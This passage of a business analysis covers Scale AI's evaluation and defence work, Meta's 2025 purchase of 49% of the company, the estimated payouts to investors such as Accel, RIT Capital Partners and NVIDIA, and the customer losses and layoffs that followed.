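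Scale said in 2024 that it planned to have third parties help review its leaderboards. The two outsiders it quoted in support of the leaderboards have some connection to the company. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which later made Humanity's Last Exam with Scale. Craig Martell, who called Scale an "independent, third-party" evaluator, had led the Pentagon's AI office, a Scale customer.

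### Government and military work

Scale tests models for governments and also builds systems for them. In January 2022 it won one of its largest early agreements, a US defence agreement reported at $249 million that gave federal agencies access to its own tools. That figure is the maximum agencies could order, so Scale may have been paid less.

In May 2023 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps agreed to use Donovan, Scale's language-model system for the military, on a classified network. That August, visitors to DEF CON, a hacking convention, used Scale's testing platform to try to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. The Pentagon gave Scale a one-year contract in February 2024 to test language models for military use.

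A year later, the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, chose Scale as an outside evaluator. Scale AI says the two would develop tests together, on subjects that might include maths, reasoning and coding. Developers could then have Scale test their models before release and share the results with safety institutes in several countries. This would save the government the cost of building its own testing operation. But developers did not have to take part, and those that did could withhold their results from the institute, including bad scores.

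Meanwhile, Scale was building more systems for governments. It had worked with Meta to make Defense Llama, a military version of Meta's language model. In February 2025 it signed a five-year agreement with Qatar to improve public services with AI. The following month it won a multimillion-dollar Pentagon contract for Thunderforge, a project to help commanders plan the movements of ships, planes and other equipment. Anduril and Microsoft are also involved, and the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe are meant to use it first. In 2026 Scale was adapting FORTRESS, its benchmark for national security and public safety risks, for government use.

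There is a reasonable case for hiring one company to do both. Liu argues that Scale learns how models behave in practice by working with researchers, businesses and governments. A team that has watched officers use a planning system is more likely to know which mistakes matter, and can write more realistic tests. The company may also already have staff cleared to work with classified material, which a new evaluator would have to arrange.

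The main argument against having Scale test models for government agencies is that the results can affect its own sales. If Scale finds a serious fault in a model that it also uses in a military product, it may lose business by reporting it. Defense Llama is an especially awkward example because Scale made it with Meta, which now owns part of Scale. An agency could still use Scale's expertise if it kept control of the test questions and hired someone else to test any model that Scale sells or builds on.

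## What did Meta's 2025 deal do to Scale and to investors such as NVIDIA?

On 12 June 2025 Meta announced it was investing in Scale and hiring Alexandr Wang to work on "superintelligence", a loose term for AI that surpasses people. According to O'Brien's *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (2025), the terms were $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, which valued the company at more than $29 billion. Investors had valued it at $13.8 billion a year earlier. Wang kept his seat on Scale's board, and Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive. Only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were to follow Wang to Meta, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025).

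### Where the money went

Most of Meta's money went to Scale's existing shareholders, who also kept their shares, as The Information reported shortly before the deal closed. Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* describes the payment as a dividend, which let investment funds return some cash to their own backers and still gain if Scale grew.

For each shareholder, the deal was much like selling Meta 49% of their shares. An investor who had owned 1% of Scale kept about 0.51% and received part of the cash.

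Meta's filing for the quarter roughly confirms the announced price. Meta (2025) recorded $13.79 billion of its payment as an investment in Scale's shares, about half a billion dollars less than the announced price. Meta did not explain the difference, which may have paid for something other than shares, such as the people it hired.

Meta also described its shares as non-voting and said it had no significant influence over Scale's operations. Newcomer, citing one unnamed person, reported before the deal closed that Meta would transfer its voting rights to Wang, who had not previously controlled the company. Both accounts could be true, because Meta casts no votes in either case. But if the shares carry no votes, Wang has about as much voting power as before. If he votes Meta's 49%, he needs to own only a little over 1% of the company himself to have a majority.

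Meta's filing does not mention any such arrangement, so Wang's control of Scale is possible but unconfirmed. Whether or not he has control, a senior Meta executive sits on Scale's board. Meta's statement about influence is an accounting judgement, and it may not reassure a rival deciding whether to send Scale its data.

### Why Meta bought shares without votes

The usual explanation is antitrust law. US companies must notify regulators before large purchases of voting shares and wait before completing them, but purchases of non-voting shares are generally exempt. Meta also had reason for caution in June 2025 because it was awaiting a ruling in a federal antitrust suit over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

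Other large companies had already hired startups' leaders without buying the startups. Microsoft hired the head of the chatbot company Inflection AI, and Google and Amazon made similar deals with Character.AI and Adept. Inflection's investors got an immediate return, and a smaller Inflection carried on, selling to businesses.

Neither Meta nor Scale gave antitrust as the reason for the deal's structure, which had other advantages. Buying all of Scale at the same valuation would have cost Meta twice as much and removed any remaining chance of keeping Google and OpenAI as Scale's customers.

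Axios noted that regulators could still object, since an exemption from advance notice does not protect a deal from a later challenge. No regulator appears to have challenged this one publicly.

### What $100 of Series F shares returned

Suppose an investor bought $100 of Scale shares at the Series F price, when all the shares together were worth $13.8 billion. If Scale had paid out the whole $14.3 billion and had issued no other shares in between, each $100 would have brought in

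$100 × 14.3 / 13.8 ≈ $104 in cash.

The investor also kept the shares. Meta's price implies a value of $14.3 billion / 0.49, or about $29.2 billion, for the whole company. The earlier holders' remaining 51% was therefore worth $14.9 billion, and the shares that had cost $100 were worth

$100 × 14.9 / 13.8 ≈ $108.

This assumes that Scale was worth $29.2 billion after the cash had gone out. That is in some doubt, because The Information put the value at $28 billion "including the cash invested". If the $29.2 billion included the cash, the business was worth only $14.9 billion, and the retained shares were worth about $55 instead of $108. The higher figure fits Meta's accounts better, because Meta has continued to carry its stake at close to what it paid, and 49% of a $14.9 billion company would be worth only about $7.3 billion. But Meta may have been willing to overpay for the shares to get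 Wang.

The cash figure is approximate too. If Scale distributed only the $13.79 billion that Meta booked as shares, the payout falls from $104 to $100. Shares issued to staff after May 2024 would have reduced it further, by about $5 if the share count had grown by 5%. Share classes can also have different dividend rights, and Scale has not published those terms.

Two investors have disclosed what they received. RIT Capital Partners, a British investment trust, bought its shares in April 2021. The trust reports in *Scale AI, Inc* that it got back about 1.7 times its investment in cash and kept some equity. If it paid the price of that month's funding round, which valued Scale at $7.3 billion, the simple calculation gives 1.96 times. Scale having about 15% more shares by the time of the deal would explain the gap, and that increase is plausible over four years that included the Series F.

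Toloka.vc, a Ukrainian group of small investors, put $2 million into Scale in October 2024. According to InVenture's *Toloka.vc Announces Dividend Payout from Scale.com Investment Made in October 2024*, it received 112.2% of that amount, or about $112 per $100 invested, compared with the $104 calculated above. Toloka.vc's other figures suggest that it paid slightly more than the Series F price, so a discount probably doesn't explain the difference. The $13.8 billion valuation may have counted some shares, such as unvested staff options, that had no claim on the dividend, in which case the payout was divided among fewer shares.

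Accel had the largest known payout. Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Backer Accel Set for $2.5 Billion Windfall on Meta Deal* (2025) reports that the firm, which first invested when Wang was a teenager, expected more than $2.5 billion. That is over a sixth of what Meta paid.

NVIDIA has not published its payout, which can't be estimated well because the size of its stake is undisclosed. Each 1% of Scale that NVIDIA held before the deal would have brought it up to about $143 million. If it was treated like the other investors, it probably recovered, within about 13 months, roughly what it had spent in the Series F, and made a profit on any shares it had bought earlier at a lower price.

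### The customers who left

Scale told customers that it would remain independent and keep serving them, but several were unwilling to share their plans with a company half owned by Meta. Google had intended to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 before it pulled back, according to Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*. That would have been a tenth of the $2 billion in revenue Scale expected that year.

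*알렉산드르 왕 메타행 이후 계속되는 후폭풍…스케일AI, SW 엔지니어 추가 감원*, by the Korean journalist 유진 (2026), reports that OpenAI and Microsoft also reduced their work with Scale. No comparable amounts for them seem to be public. Some of these customers may have returned or never fully left. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) still lists OpenAI and Google among the companies whose models Scale helps to improve.

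Competitors were ready to take the work. Handshake, a job-search network for graduates, had noticed data companies recruiting people with doctorates through its site, and in January 2025 it began supplying such experts to AI developers itself. Its chief executive told Newcomer that enquiries had jumped around the time of the Meta deal. Mercor, which also recruits experts, had raised money at a $2 billion valuation earlier that year.

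In July 2025, about a month after the deal, Scale laid off around 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and ended the contracts of 500 other workers. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* says the cuts were in the group that prepares training data for chatbots. Droege blamed changes in demand.

He may have been partly right. Developers already wanted more work from specialists and less simple labelling, and the largest were doing more of their data work themselves. Scale would have faced those problems without the Meta deal. But the timing, and the fact that the customers who pulled back compete with Meta, suggest that the deal made them much worse.

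GovTech's *Bay Area AI Company Cuts Staffing Following $14.3B Meta Investment* describes Scale as well funded despite the layoffs and planning to hire in the units that serve businesses and governments. Scale seems to have done so. It had about 1,400 employees before the July cuts, which should have left about 1,200, and Faisal puts the number at roughly 1,300 in mid-2026.

### Revenue and the turn to applications

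Scale does not publish accounts, so its revenue can only be estimated. InVenture cites a PitchBook figure of about $1.3 billion for 2024. For 2026, 유진 cites a Forbes estimate of more than $1 billion, while Faisal describes the same figure as Scale's own aim.

유진 treats this as a sign of growth. If the PitchBook figure is right, though, $1 billion would be a fall from 2024 and half of what Scale had expected for 2025. "More than $1 billion" could mean much more, but Scale would have had good reason to announce it if it had passed its old $2 billion target.

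Much of the new business comes from applications, meaning AI systems that Scale builds for a particular company or agency. Its recent customers include the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, and the law firm Simpson Thacher. In August 2026 Francis deSouza replaced Droege as chief executive. He had been chief operating officer of Google Cloud and, before that, ran the gene-sequencing company Illumina.

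*Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Scale's applications business was on track to overtake its data business within 18 months. Investors would want to know whether this is because applications are growing quickly or because data sales are shrinking.

Scale says it is committed to both. In Scale AI's *Scale Appoints Paul Vogel as Chief Financial Officer* (2026), deSouza says that Scale is expanding its applications business and deepening its work with the leading AI developers. The announcement, dated 1 December 2026, said that Vogel, a former finance chief of Spotify, would join in January 2027.

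Two days later Business Insider reported that Scale was cutting jobs in its frontier data team, which does that work for AI developers. Scale confirmed the cuts without giving a number, but a person familiar with them said there were dozens. Scale said it was still investing in the business and was reorganising the team around what customers now needed. One engineer who lost their job had joined only recently, after being laid off by Amazon earlier in the year, so Scale was evidently still hiring for this kind of work in 2026. The cuts therefore look more like a change of plan than the end of a long withdrawal from the work.

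### What the retained shares are worth

Scale's investors disagreed from the start about what the deal meant. Scale told them it resembled Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, in which a rich partner helps an independent company grow. Meta argued that its sales staff could replace the lost business by selling Scale's services to other companies. One later-stage investor told Newcomer that "there's not a future of Scale as Scale" and that the deal was essentially an exit.

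That investor was close to right about the money, since a Series F buyer who had recovered the purchase price in cash had little left to lose. The prediction about the company has been less accurate. Inflection shrank after its leaders left for Microsoft, whereas Scale still has about 1,300 employees, large customers and perhaps a billion dollars of revenue. But Scale has lost its founder and some of its best customers, and it hopes to get much of its growth from a different business from the one investors backed in 2024.

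The retained shares have no public price. Under the earlier assumptions, each $1 billion of Scale's value adds about $3.70 to the value of shares that originally cost $100. Those shares are worth $108 at Meta's price and $51 at the Series F valuation of $13.8 billion.

Revenue gives another rough estimate of Scale's value. Meta's price valued Scale at 14.6 times the $2 billion in revenue it expected for 2025. At the same multiple of $1 billion in revenue, Scale would be worth $14.6 billion and the retained shares about $54 each. A buyer today might pay a lower multiple because Scale's growth has disappointed, or a higher one if its applications business is doing well. Toloka.vc's prediction, made just after the deal, that Scale could reach $62 billion to $107 billion now looks very optimistic.

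Meta's accounts show no sign of a loss on Scale so far. Like NVIDIA, Meta carries its Scale shares at cost until similar ones sell at a different price. At the end of March 2026, it reported total write-downs of $624 million on all the holdings it values this way, the same as before it invested in Scale. Upward adjustments had risen by only about $200 million since June 2025, so Meta cannot have marked Scale up by much.

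This is weak evidence that Scale is still worth $29 billion. If nobody has sold comparable shares, Meta has no new price to use and decides for itself whether a write-down is needed.

RIT Capital Partners still lists Scale as a current investment that it has "partially exited". In RIT's *Report and Accounts 2025*, the manager names Scale among the year's strong realisations, meaning money received from investments. The manager also reports a large rise in the valuation of SpaceX, another holding, but mentions no such rise for Scale.

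Holders need a buyer, another dividend or a stock market listing to get cash from the shares they kept. Before the Meta deal, some investors described Scale as likely to go public. Vogel helped design Spotify's 2018 listing, which makes him a natural choice for a company considering one, but Scale has announced no plan to list.

### What changed for NVIDIA

NVIDIA now owns about half as large a fraction of Scale as it did before the deal, assuming it has not bought or sold shares since. Its share of the votes also fell by about half if Wang votes Meta's shares, but stayed the same if those shares carry no votes. NVIDIA's holding was so small that it probably had little say in either case. The payout mattered more because it reduced or removed the risk that NVIDIA would lose money on Scale.

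As a data customer, NVIDIA had less reason than Google to worry about Meta's stake in Scale. NVIDIA published the HelpSteer datasets for anyone to use, so a competitor who saw its orders for that data would have learned little beyond what it could later download. Meta is also one of the largest buyers of NVIDIA's chips, and neither company would gain much from a dispute over training data. Data orders for unreleased models are more sensitive, since they could show Meta what NVIDIA was about to improve in its Nemotron models.

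The cuts to Scale's data teams may matter more in practice. For its later datasets, NVIDIA depended on Scale to find and manage thousands of qualified people, which takes experienced staff. NVIDIA also has more suppliers to choose from than it did in 2024. InVenture listed NVIDIA as a Scale customer in June 2025, but that was too early to reflect any decision to leave.
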